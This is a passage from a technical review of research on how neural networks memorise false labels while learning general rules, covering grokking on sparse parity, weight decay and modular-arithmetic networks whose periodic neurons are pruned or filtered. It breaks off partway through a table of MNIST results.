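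Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, measured how corrupted training examples affect the margins of clean ones. An image's margin is the smallest change to its pixels that changes the network's prediction. They corrupted 20% of the training examples for MNIST networks with one hidden layer, and 10% for CIFAR-10 networks. False labels clearly shrank the margins of the clean training images, while inputs of Gaussian noise left them about the same, especially in larger networks. They argue that falsely labelled images lie close to clean ones, so the network must draw boundaries between them.

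Gradients suggest that clean and mislabelled examples use largely the same weights. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) compared the average gradients of the two groups in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10% label noise. If the groups trained separate weights, their gradients would not overlap and would have a cosine similarity of zero. For most of the time the network was learning the false labels, the similarity was below −0.75 in every layer, which means that both groups were changing largely the same weights in opposite directions. However, the network was convolutional, so some sharing was built in because it applied the same weights at many positions in every image. A fully connected network might show less sharing.

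Theunissen's doctoral thesis, *Generalization in deep learning* (2021), provides the best later evidence for a division. He trained a network with three layers of 512 neurons on MNIST with 25% false labels, and scored each neuron's sensitivity to corrupted examples. He then compared each neuron's final weights with its weights at the point of lowest test error, before the network had fitted most of the false labels. The least sensitive neurons tended to keep their earlier weights, while most of the others changed a lot. Among networks of different widths, more neurons kept their weights in the widest networks that could fit all the labels. So perhaps a wide network can store the noise in some neurons without changing the ones that carry the rule.

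However, the sensitivity score depends on how often a neuron fires. For each class, Theunissen took the share of the neuron's sample set made up of corrupted examples of that class, multiplied it by the share of all such examples that activate the neuron, and then added up the products. If a fraction p of the labels are false, a neuron that fires for the same fraction q of clean and corrupted examples scores p × q. With 25% false labels, it scores 0.25 if it always fires and 0.025 if it fires for a tenth of the examples. A neuron that rarely fires also receives few updates, so its weights would tend to change little even if it had nothing to do with the rule. The thesis rejects a simpler measure, the share of corrupted examples in a sample set, as "generally uninformative", although polarisation uses the same share, calculated separately for each class.

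### A network as an ensemble

Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, argue that a large network can fit noisy labels and still generalise because it acts as an average of subnetworks, each of which fits all the training labels. In their account, no part of the network is reserved for noise. They compare the network to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree fits its training data very closely, noise included, but the trees make different mistakes on new data, and averaging removes many of those mistakes.

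Their networks had ten hidden layers of 100 neurons and distinguished between two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The final score is a weighted sum of the activations g_m in the last hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ_m w_m g_m(x).

Each weight w_m can be split into K shares that add up to w_m. The first shares of all the weights define a component f₁, the second shares define f₂, and so on, and the components add up to f. To find a useful split, Olson and colleagues used linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. They required that

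- the shares of each weight add up to the original weight,
- each component give a share of zero to a randomly chosen half of the neurons, and
- each component classify every training example correctly.

Two components then have about 25 of the 100 neurons in common.

The first experiment used 400 points in a square. Points inside a small circle had the label +1, and points outside had it with a probability of 15%, so the data was very noisy. The program found eight components. Each fitted all 400 labels and had a test accuracy between 79% and 82%, compared with 85% for the full network. The average correlation between the components' errors was 0.6.

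A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much averaging can help. If K equally noisy estimates have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K times the variance of one. With K = 8 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.65, so averaging removes about a third of the variance. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.25, it removes about two thirds.

Olson and colleagues also compared networks with random forests on 116 real datasets, from fields such as credit scoring, ecology and health. Most were small, with a median of 601 training examples, and the networks had on average 155 weights per example. The random forest was more accurate than the plain network on 72 of the datasets, and its average accuracy over all 116 was 2.4 percentage points higher. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced this gap to 1.5 points. These results show that heavily overparameterised networks can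 perform fairly well on small, noisy datasets, but they don't explain why.

The evidence about the mechanism comes from a smaller group of two-class datasets with at least 500 examples, where the network had fitted the training data perfectly. Olson and colleagues split each network into ten components and found that the components' errors tended to have low correlations. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, the correlation was about 0.25, and the full network beat its best component in every random division of the data. On an Australian credit dataset, the best component beat the full network by 6% on average. This comparison favours the component, because they picked the best of ten by its test score, but it shows that averaging isn't always an obvious gain.

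The linear program requires every component to fit the noise, so I would not read too much into the fact that they all do. The finding is that such a split exists. The shares can also be negative, or larger than the original weight, so a component is not simply the network with some neurons switched off. All the components also use the same earlier layers. By the last hidden layer, the network may already have mostly sorted the examples by their training labels, in which case many groups of neurons could produce those labels. This fits Olson and colleagues' report that in several experiments they could find no valid split for networks with few hidden layers.

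In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by keeping a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, setting the others to zero and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. About 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to keep training accuracy near 100% on CIFAR-10, and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100. Above these sizes, the group's test error approached that of 20 full networks averaged together. The remaining gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, as the error of an average does when its parts have independent errors.

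These were standard datasets with no false labels added. Still, if the CIFAR-100 network had memorised some of its labels, it can't have stored each one in a few dedicated neurons of the last layer, because a random group of 200 neurons would often have missed them. The redundancy appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they fitted the training set perfectly. It was absent on ImageNet, where even the widest network misclassified about 8% of the training images.

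### An experiment to decide between them

The two accounts predict different results if researchers take a network that has fitted planted false labels and switch off the neurons that respond more to falsely labelled examples than to clean ones of the same class. If these neurons store the noise, the network should return the true labels instead of the false ones, and test accuracy should hold steady or improve. If the network is an ensemble, switching off these neurons should have little more effect than switching off the same number at random. With either set switched off, the network should keep most of the false labels until few neurons remain, and test accuracy should gradually fall. Kou and colleagues' theory of two-layer networks suggests the same result.

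It is essential to compare removing the chosen neurons with removing random ones. Theunissen and colleagues found that falsely labelled training images have much smaller margins than clean ones, so almost any damage to a network is likely to stop it predicting the false labels before it affects the clean ones. The random neurons should also fire about as often as the chosen ones, since removing neurons that fire often does more damage.

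Neither Theunissen, Davel and Barnard nor Olson and colleagues ran this experiment. The polarisation results cover every layer of networks trained without weight decay, but Doimo and colleagues found independent copies only in the last layer of networks trained with weight decay. Both accounts could be partly right if the middle layers separate a falsely labelled 3 from the other 3s and the last layer then holds many copies of the result. Ablating one layer at a time, in networks trained with and without weight decay, would test this.

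## Does a sparse subnetwork take over when a network begins to generalise?

On some small tasks, a network fits its training data early but begins to predict new examples correctly only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. Test accuracy went from chance to perfect well after the networks had overfitted, a jump they named grokking. Networks needed more training to generalise when the dataset was smaller. Because fitting and generalising happen at different times on these tasks, researchers can check whether the same neurons are responsible for both.

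Merrill and colleagues concluded that a few neurons take over from a much larger group when the network begins to generalise.

### Three bits out of forty

Each input in the task is a list of 40 bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of three of these bits. Their positions are the same in every example, but the network has to discover them. The other 37 bits are irrelevant. Flipping any one of the three relevant bits flips the label, so knowing only one or two of them gives no information about it. This rule, known as a sparse parity, has only eight cases, and each occurs about 125 times in the 1,000 training examples. But the irrelevant bits differ from example to example, so a large network can use them to fit the labels without learning the rule.

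The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and about 42,000 parameters, and its prediction is the sign of its output. Merrill and colleagues trained five of these networks, each with its own training data and starting weights, and tested them all on the same 100 new inputs. They used a weight decay of 0.01 and the loss max(0, 1 − f(x)y), where f(x) is the output and y is the label. This loss is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

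The active subnetwork is the smallest group from the top of their ranking by incoming weights that reproduces all the full network's predictions on a chosen set of inputs. Its number of neurons is the network's effective sparsity. (Despite the name, a lower number means a sparser network.)

Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. After the jump, the five networks had active subnetworks of 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons, so less than 1% of each network's neurons determined all of its predictions.

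Merrill and colleagues then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their average weight norm was about the same as that of the other neurons. It then grew rapidly, while most of the others decayed towards zero. The researchers also ran the small group and the remaining neurons separately, and measured how often each agreed with the full network on the test inputs. At the jump, the small group began to reproduce the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons agreed with it less often. The same pattern appeared with a parity of four bits and with a tenth of the weight decay.

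Merrill and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their incoming weights at the end of training, so the chosen neurons were bound to have large norms by then. The remaining neurons make up over 99% of the total, so their close agreement with the full network before the jump in test accuracy isn't surprising either. The more informative findings are that so few neurons can match the full network, that they begin to do so just as test accuracy rises, and that the other 99% then stop matching it. Merrill and colleagues believe that the norm growth causes the takeover, but they didn't test this by, for example, capping the norms of the chosen neurons.

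The delay is easy to reproduce. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a long plateau before generalisation for parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) ran the 3-in-40 parity task 20 times. On average, the network reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. Leon then added one mechanism that keeps only the strongest 35% of the input connections and another that adjusts each neuron's threshold so that it fires close to a target rate. With both, the network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 22, with an active subnetwork of about seven neurons. Pushing the network towards a sparse solution therefore made it generalise sooner, as we would expect if sparsity helps it find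 the rule.

### A four-neuron solution that training misses

Merrill and colleagues suggest an explanation for the sizes 6 and 8. A network can compute the parity of three bits with eight neurons, each responding to one of the eight possible patterns. They also constructed a version with six, in which four neurons detect the patterns whose product is +1 and two broader neurons supply the answer −1 for the rest. The trained networks may use variants of these constructions, but the only evidence is that the neuron counts match.

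An even smaller solution exists. Let X be the sum of the three relevant bits, which can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The output is

1 + 2·relu(X − 1) − relu(X + 1) − relu(−X − 1),

where relu is the ReLU function. The constant 1 takes up a fourth neuron, which has no incoming weights, only a bias (a fixed number that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs). The formula gives the right answer in all four cases:

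| X | 2·relu(X − 1) | relu(X + 1) | relu(−X − 1) | Output | Product of the three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | +1 |

None of the five trained networks learned this solution, so training with weight decay doesn't simply lead to the smallest network that can do the task. Effective sparsity is only an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, because it is measured using only groups from the top of the ranking. The constant neuron here would rank last by incoming weights.

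### Why weight decay could favour the rule

Once a network fits its training data, the training loss changes its weights little, but weight decay continues to shrink them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this favours the most efficient circuit, meaning the internal mechanism that produces the largest scores for the correct labels from a given weight norm. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to give the correct label a score of 10, and a generalising circuit needs a norm of only 20 for the same score. The weight decay penalty is proportional to the squared norm, so the two penalties are in the ratio 9 to 4. Strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one can therefore lower the network's total loss.

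For this to produce grokking, the network must also learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation whose output was a weighted sum of two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Test loss fell late when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables were learned equally fast, and test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

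A memorising circuit has to store every additional training example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. The efficiency of a generalising circuit should stay the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them mainly on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on addition modulo 113.

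- In networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, the norm needed for a given score should rise with the number of examples. It did, while in networks that had generalised it stayed flat.
- A network that has grokked should return to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. Test accuracy did fall to nearly zero, with a sharp threshold in the size of the smaller dataset. They called this ungrokking.
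- Weight decay makes both circuits pay for their norm, so changing its strength should not move that threshold. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

These predictions are unusually specific, and the ungrokking results also held on other tasks. The evidence for mixtures is weaker, because they appeared in few runs and the theory did not strictly require them. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself tend towards efficient circuits.

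But the two circuits need not be separate groups of neurons, because the same neurons can contribute to both parts of a sum. An efficient circuit also need not use few neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight u contributes u·relu(w·x) to the output. Doubling w and halving u leaves the output unchanged, so weight decay pushes each neuron towards the balance with the smallest penalty, where |u| equals ‖w‖. The neuron's penalty, (‖w‖² + u²)/2, is then |u|·‖w‖, which we can call its strength. The total penalty is the sum of the strengths. Weight decay therefore removes neurons that no longer help to fit the data, but it penalises a single neuron of strength 6 as much as six copies of strength 1.

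### How much the size depends on the training method

If weight decay doesn't determine whether a network keeps one strong neuron or several weaker copies, some other feature of training must. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, identified one in networks trained on addition modulo 31. Under ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. Weight decay outweighs the small gradients, so the neurons that receive them end up with almost no influence on the next layer. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients for neurons in the first hidden layer to equal size without changing their directions.

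They measured concentration with the effective neuron count,

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

where a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. The count equals the number of neurons if all the norms are the same, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Ordinary training gave a count of about 154 out of 256, and equal gradients gave 254. Both networks solved the problem with the same kind of periodic functions, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. The contrast was greater in a layer of 2,048 neurons, where the counts were 332 and 2,046.

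Sager and colleagues' results partly support Merrill and colleagues. Under ordinary training, the neurons had nearly equal outgoing weights when the network first fitted its data, and the weights became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before generalisation. But the weights don't need to stay concentrated for the network to generalise. When Sager and colleagues switched to equal gradients after grokking, the outgoing weights spread over nearly the whole layer within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The same switch spread the solution over more neurons on sparse parity, although those networks generalised without a delay. A generalising subnetwork is therefore small partly because of the training method.

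Even the spread-out networks contained fairly small groups of neurons that could do the task. Sager and colleagues removed neurons one by one from the layer of 2,048, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm on the training data. The ordinary networks needed 33 to 98 of these neurons to keep 95% test accuracy, and the spread-out ones needed 138 to 229. So finding a small group that can do the task doesn't show that the remaining neurons do something else, since they may hold further copies of the same rule.

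### Structure or weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offer another explanation of grokking, which attributes the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large weight norm, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its data at once, but generalises only when its norm has shrunk into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

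Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether the pattern of connections matters beyond the norm of the weights. They trained a network until it generalised, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They call the result a grokked ticket, after the lottery ticket hypothesis that large networks contain small subnetworks which train well on their own. When they retrained a ticket, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. This happened on modular arithmetic, sparse parity and handwritten digits, among other tasks. Tickets from networks that had not yet generalised didn't fully generalise.

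A ticket has a smaller weight norm and fewer connections than the full network, and either could explain why it generalises faster. Minegishi and colleagues trained full networks with starting weights scaled down to the ticket's norm, and these generalised much more slowly than the ticket. Networks with as few connections as the ticket, chosen before training at random or by standard methods, were also much slower. This is good evidence that it matters which connections remain. The norm is still relevant, though. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a fixed parity task and weight decay, a fourfold range of learning rates changed the time networks took to grok about fourfold, but the norm at which they grokked by only about 3%.

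Minegishi and colleagues also took networks that had memorised their training data, froze the weights, and used an algorithm to learn which ones to remove. Test accuracy reached 92% on average. This doesn't show that the rule was already present in the memorising network, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, and the same algorithm can find accurate subnetworks among random weights. In another experiment, a ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalised fully without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by guiding training to the right structure, and is unnecessary once that structure is in place. Their tickets are sets of individual connections, so the results don't show that whole neurons specialise.

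### What the dense network was doing

Merrill and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of a small group of neurons taking over a network's predictions, but its training data had no false labels, so the dense network had no noise to memorise. After the jump in test accuracy, the small group can fit the training examples by itself, so the network still fits them when the other neurons decay. If some labels were false, another part of the network would have to keep fitting them.

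Merrill and colleagues write that the dense network is "not exactly memorizing". Their evidence comes from small transformers trained on arithmetic. Before grokking, test accuracy was near zero on division but above chance on addition, where it matched the share of test questions that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set. For example, a network could use 3 + 5 to answer 5 + 3. The transformers had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition before they learned to add. The parity task has no such shortcut, so this is only indirect evidence about the dense network in that task.

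Other work casts doubt on whether two subnetworks need to compete. *MINAR* (2026) examined a network trained to carry out an algorithm, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. A large generalising circuit appeared early, and training then trimmed it. The extra connections had been a necessary part of that early circuit, rather than part of a separate memorising one. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and that grokking only brings memorised facts into circuits that already exist. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. Neither has hidden neurons that could compete.

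Similar jumps can happen without memorisation. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network without activation functions, which can only compute linear functions and so could not fit the random noise in its training data. They started it in a state where it had learned only one of two useful features, and gave it 25 training examples. Training and test error stayed level for about 1,500 epochs, with test error higher, and then both fell sharply when random fluctuations in training carried the network out of that state. In ordinary grokking, by contrast, the network already fits its training data perfectly before the jump. So a late jump in test performance isn't in itself evidence of a switch from memorising to generalising.

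Leon also studied a task in which a network can generalise late while still fitting false labels. The inputs form four clusters, two per class, in 40,000 dimensions, and 5% of the 200 training labels are false. With all of Leon's added mechanisms, the network fitted every training label by step 219 and reached perfect test accuracy at step 2,310. In the main experiments, the networks that generalised had essentially no dead neurons (neurons that never respond to any input), compared with about 71% in the parity networks that generalised fastest. Perhaps a network can't shrink to a few neurons while still fitting false labels. But weight decay was also 100 times weaker in the cluster task, which could by itself explain why more neurons survived.

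## Where is the rule when a network learns arithmetic from partly false answers?

Modular addition means finding the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number P, so with P = 113 the answer to 50 + 80 is 17. The task suits the question because mathematicians can write down weights that implement the rule exactly, so researchers know what to look for inside a trained network. They have no such exact solution for tasks involving photographs. The false answers are random.

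### How a network can add with waves

The networks in most of these experiments have one hidden layer. Each neuron holds three lists of P weights: u has one weight for each value of a, v has one for each value of b, and w has one for each possible answer c. If φ is the activation function, the score for answer c is a sum over all the neurons:

f_c(a, b) = Σ w_c φ(u_a + v_b).

One solution uses cosine waves. Each neuron has a frequency ω, which is the number of times its wave repeats between 0 and P:

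u_a = cos(2πωa/P + α), v_b = cos(2πωb/P + β), w_c = cos(2πωc/P + α + β).

The phases α and β shift the input waves and can differ from neuron to neuron, but the output phase must equal their sum. Doshi and colleagues work through the case φ(x) = x². Multiplying out w_c(u_a + v_b)² gives a sum of cosines, and in one of them the phases cancel:

½ cos(2πω(a + b − c)/P).

This term is largest when c is the right answer. The other terms still depend on the neurons' phases, so they mostly cancel when summed over many neurons with different phases. For P = 113 there are 56 frequencies. If a network uses them all equally, the cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and −½ for each of the 112 wrong ones. A single frequency would also put the right answer first, but only 0.15% ahead of the next-highest answer.

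Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, proved that the same cosines work with the ReLU if there are enough neurons. On average, a neuron then contributes about 0.135 times the cosine of 2πω(a + b − c)/P. This works because the ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2. The |x|/2 part is the same for x and −x, as x² is, and it produces the useful cosine. The x/2 part treats a and b separately, so it can't add them. Wang and colleagues also found very low test accuracy in networks trained with the tanh function, which has no part that is the same for x and −x.

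### Sorting neurons by how periodic they are

Doshi and colleagues used this solution to look for separate groups of neurons. They trained networks of 500 neurons with φ(x) = x² on half of all pairs modulo 97, and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the test set and the training answers, including the false ones.

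To measure how periodic a neuron is, they took the Fourier transform of each of its weight lists, which rewrites the list as a sum of waves. If x̃_k is the entry for wave k, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the list is

IPR = Σ|x̃_k|⁴ / (Σ|x̃_k|²)².

For a list of 113 weights, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if only one entry of the list's Fourier transform is nonzero, and 1/113, or about 0.009, if all the entries are equally large. Random weights score around 0.02. A pure cosine scores 0.5 because the standard transform splits it equally between two mirror-image entries, or 1 if the calculation merges them. Liu and Lu, who use the same measure, give the lower limit as one over the number of neurons, but it should be one over the length of the list.

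Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPR over each neuron's three lists. In the networks that had both generalised and memorised, the neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the lowest-IPR neurons first reduced accuracy on the false answers, while accuracy on the test set and on the true training answers stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the score expected from the rule alone. Removing the highest-IPR neurons first reduced test accuracy, but the network still returned the false answers.

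Removing neurons in both orders gives good evidence for a division of labour. Removing the low-IPR neurons would prove little by itself, because memorised labels tend to be fragile. But fragility can't explain why the network loses the rule before the false answers when the periodic neurons are removed first. In networks with moderate weight decay, which had memorised only some of the false answers, removing periodic neurons even raised accuracy on the false answers, apparently because those neurons had been pushing the output towards the true answers.

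The outputs fit this account. On a falsely labelled training example, the network gave high scores to both the false answer and the true one, and returned whichever scored higher. Weight decay lowered the false answer's score and left fewer neurons with a low IPR. BatchNorm, a layer that rescales each neuron's activation, left these neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output.

However, in networks with little or no weight decay, the neurons with a low IPR both memorised and helped to cancel the unwanted terms left by the cosines. Doshi and colleagues could see this in the test loss, which rose and fell irregularly as they pruned neurons. The effect hardly shows in accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores highest.

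The size of the generalising group also varies with the width of the network. Doshi and colleagues pruned networks of 500 to 10,000 neurons, with 40 runs, and counted how many neurons each needed to keep generalising. The number rose with width, but more slowly than the width did. A wider network therefore spreads the rule over more neurons, but can lose a larger share of its neurons and still generalise.

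### Larger networks and heavier noise

Liu and Lu tested more false answers and a wider range of network sizes. They trained networks of 17 to 4,097 neurons on addition modulo 113, using half of all pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The validation and test answers were all true. Their standard network used ReLU and a weight decay of 0.1, and trained for 200,000 epochs. Every training step used the whole training set (full-batch training). By default they used a single random seed, so small differences between their networks may not mean much.

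As the number of neurons increased, test error rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent. The error peaked around the size at which a network could just fit all its training answers. Beyond that size, larger ReLU networks generalised better. Stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger networks because it left less capacity for memorising.

Networks with φ(x) = x² or the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, stopped improving beyond some size. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues had found that going from 500 to 5,000 neurons greatly improved their ReLU networks but slightly harmed those with φ(x) = x². Liu and Lu suggest that symmetric activation functions leave less room for noise alongside the rule. This could explain why the x² networks stopped improving, but not why the GELU networks did, because the GELU contains the same asymmetric x/2 term as the ReLU.

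Another of Liu and Lu's experiments shows that test accuracy depends on what kind of noise a network can store. If u and v are the same list in every neuron, the network must give a + b and b + a the same answer. Such networks can't fit random noise, which usually assigns the two sums different false answers, and their test accuracy varied irregularly with size. When Liu and Lu gave both sums the same false answer, large enough networks fitted all the noise, and test accuracy rose with size again.

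### Keeping one frequency in every neuron

At high noise rates, a ReLU network often answered test questions incorrectly. Liu and Lu asked whether the network had failed to learn the rule or had learned it but not used it successfully. To find out, they identified each neuron's strongest frequency in w and kept only that frequency in w, u and v, a method they call frequency filtration.

At 80% noise, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, which shows that the original had learned the rule. A network built from what the filter removed mainly returned the false answers and did poorly on the test set.

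The filter forces each neuron into the shape of the known solution but leaves the phases as training set them, so it doesn't supply the rule by itself. If the phases were random, the useful cosines would be shifted by different amounts in different neurons and would cancel out. The filtered network therefore works only if the output phase is close to the sum of the input phases in most neurons. Liu and Lu found that it was, though less closely at higher noise rates. The filter uses no labels, but it does rely on knowing that the rule is periodic, and researchers wouldn't have that kind of knowledge for most tasks.

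Liu and Lu also changed the activation function after training, without changing the weights. Replacing the ReLU with x², or with a reversed ReLU that is nonzero only for negative inputs, preserved or improved test accuracy and reduced accuracy on the false answers. The standard ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2 and the reversed one equals −x/2 + |x|/2, so the swap keeps |x|/2, which carries the rule, and reverses the sign of x/2. The memorised false answers must therefore have depended partly on x/2.

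These results support the idea that the rule and the noise lie in separable directions in the weights. Each neuron has 339 weights, in three lists. One frequency takes up only six dimensions of this 339-dimensional space, an amplitude and a phase for each list. The rule lies in those six dimensions, and most of the noise lies in the other 333. But the six dimensions involve nearly every weight of the neuron, and Liu and Lu kept them in every neuron of the network.

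The separation isn't exact, because the filtered network and the leftover network don't add up to the original. Suppose the kept waves give a neuron an input of 1 and the removed waves give it −3. The original neuron receives −2 and outputs 0, but when the two halves run separately, they output 1 and 0. The original network also multiplies activations caused by one set of waves by output weights from the other, which neither half does on its own.

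The method worked less well on a transformer trained on the same task. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, which raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered the share of false answers it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Some memorised answers remained, so the noise either overlaps with the strongest frequencies or is also stored in earlier layers.

### Choosing whole neurons

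Liu and Lu then tried to separate the rule from the noise by selecting neurons. They ranked the neurons by IPR, calculated from w alone, or by a measure that doesn't assume a periodic rule:

strength = max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|).

A ReLU neuron's strength is the most it could add to any answer's score. If its largest weights in u, v and w are 0.5, 0.7 and 2, its strength is 2 × (0.5 + 0.7) = 2.4. On addition, strong neurons also tended to have a high IPR. On multiplication, where the weights aren't periodic in the original order of the numbers, selecting neurons by strength improved test accuracy noticeably and selecting them by IPR didn't.

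The selection algorithm has three steps.

1. Rank all the neurons by the chosen score.
2. Run the top neuron alone, then the top two, and so on up to the full network. The group with the highest accuracy on the validation set is the generalising subnetwork.
3. Start from the bottom of the ranking and add neurons until the group returns a set share of the false training answers. This group is the memorising subnetwork.

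The method needs about 2,550 correct validation examples that the network never trained on, and it needs to know which training answers are false. Since the full network is one of the candidates in the second step, the chosen group can't do worse than the full network on the validation set. Some improvement is therefore unsurprising, but its size matters.

Selecting neurons helped most when few answers were false, and at higher noise rates it helped much less than the frequency filter. Liu and Lu also applied the filter to only the selected neurons, which still worked much worse than filtering the whole network. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that a small set of neurons does the generalising. If the selected neurons had held all of the rule, filtering them should have worked about as well as filtering everything. The rejected neurons must therefore have held a useful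 share of the rule, hidden under the noise.

Doshi and colleagues' success with pruning is consistent with this. Their networks already answered nearly all test questions correctly, so pruning only had to remove the noise without harming the rule. At 80% noise, the full network's answers rarely follow the rule, so pruning would have to recover it. Storing the noise also takes about twice as many bits as at 30%, which leaves fewer neurons free of it. Liu and Lu found fewer strongly periodic neurons at higher noise rates. Lighter noise may allow neurons to specialise, since in networks that Wang and colleagues trained with 10% noise, the most periodic neurons grew almost entirely because of the true answers.

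Liu and Lu report that the generalising and memorising subnetworks don't overlap when the network is wide enough. This follows from how they chose the subnetworks, so it isn't evidence that generalising and memorising use separate neurons. They ranked the neurons and took one group from the top and the other from the bottom. In a network of 1,025 neurons, a top group of 400 and a bottom group of 500 can't share a neuron, because the groups overlap only if their sizes add up to more than the whole network.

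The result therefore shows only that both groups are fairly small compared with a wide network. This could also be true if every neuron held some of the rule and some of the noise, provided the network had enough copies of each. A stronger test would measure how many false answers the generalising group returns and how accurate the memorising group is on the test set, and compare both with random groups of the same sizes.

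### Which labels does a network learn first?

If a network learns the rule before the noise, stopping training early could leave it with only the rule. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found this order in image classifiers. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the false ones. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first.

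Liu and Lu found the opposite order in modular arithmetic. Early in training, accuracy on the false answers rose faster than accuracy on the true ones. This happened with several optimisers, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were false.

They explain it by comparing gradients. Let G_t be the sum of the gradients from the n_t true examples and G_f the sum from the n_f false ones. A small full-batch step lowers the loss per example in proportion to

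(‖G_t‖² + G_t·G_f)/n_t for true examples, and (‖G_f‖² + G_t·G_f)/n_f for false examples.

Liu and Lu found that G_t·G_f was negative at the start of training, so the two groups partly worked against each other. Both losses still fell, and the loss per false example fell faster. They attribute the faster fall to the smaller number of false examples, which gives each one a stronger push.

Group size can't be the whole explanation. If the gradients of different examples pointed in unrelated directions, ‖G_f‖² would grow in proportion to n_f, and dividing by n_f would give the same push at any group size. The negative term G_t·G_f would then slow the false examples more, because it is divided by the size of the smaller group. For false answers to rise first, their gradients must reinforce each other more than those of the true answers do.

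Wang and colleagues, including Liu and Lu, later found a reason why they would. Two examples reinforce each other early in training if they share an input number and an answer. Two true examples never share both. For instance, only 5 can be added to 3 to give 8. But random answers sometimes coincide, so 3 + 5 and 3 + 70 might both have the false answer 40. Training on either example then changes the weights for the input 3 to raise the score for 40. With 10% noise, and counting all 12,769 pairs, a false example has about 2 such partners on average and a true one about 0.2. The difference shrinks as the noise rate rises, which matches Liu and Lu's finding about the gap.

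To test this, Wang and colleagues took the false answers from a different table, in which each answer appears exactly once for every value of a and once for every value of b. False answers then coincide in this way only with true ones. The theory predicts that the less common kind of answer should improve faster, since it has more partners among the other kind. As predicted, the loss on the false answers fell first when they made up less than half of the data, and the loss on the true answers fell first when the false ones made up more than half. So the head start comes from chance repetitions among the labels, not from their being false.

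Liu and Lu suggest that the effect extends to images, but their MNIST figures don't show this. The last column of the table gives the share of false labels that a network would match by chance if it had memorised none of them. Each false label is one of nine wrong digits, so a wrong prediction matches it about one time in nine.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on false labels | Expected by accident |
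|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
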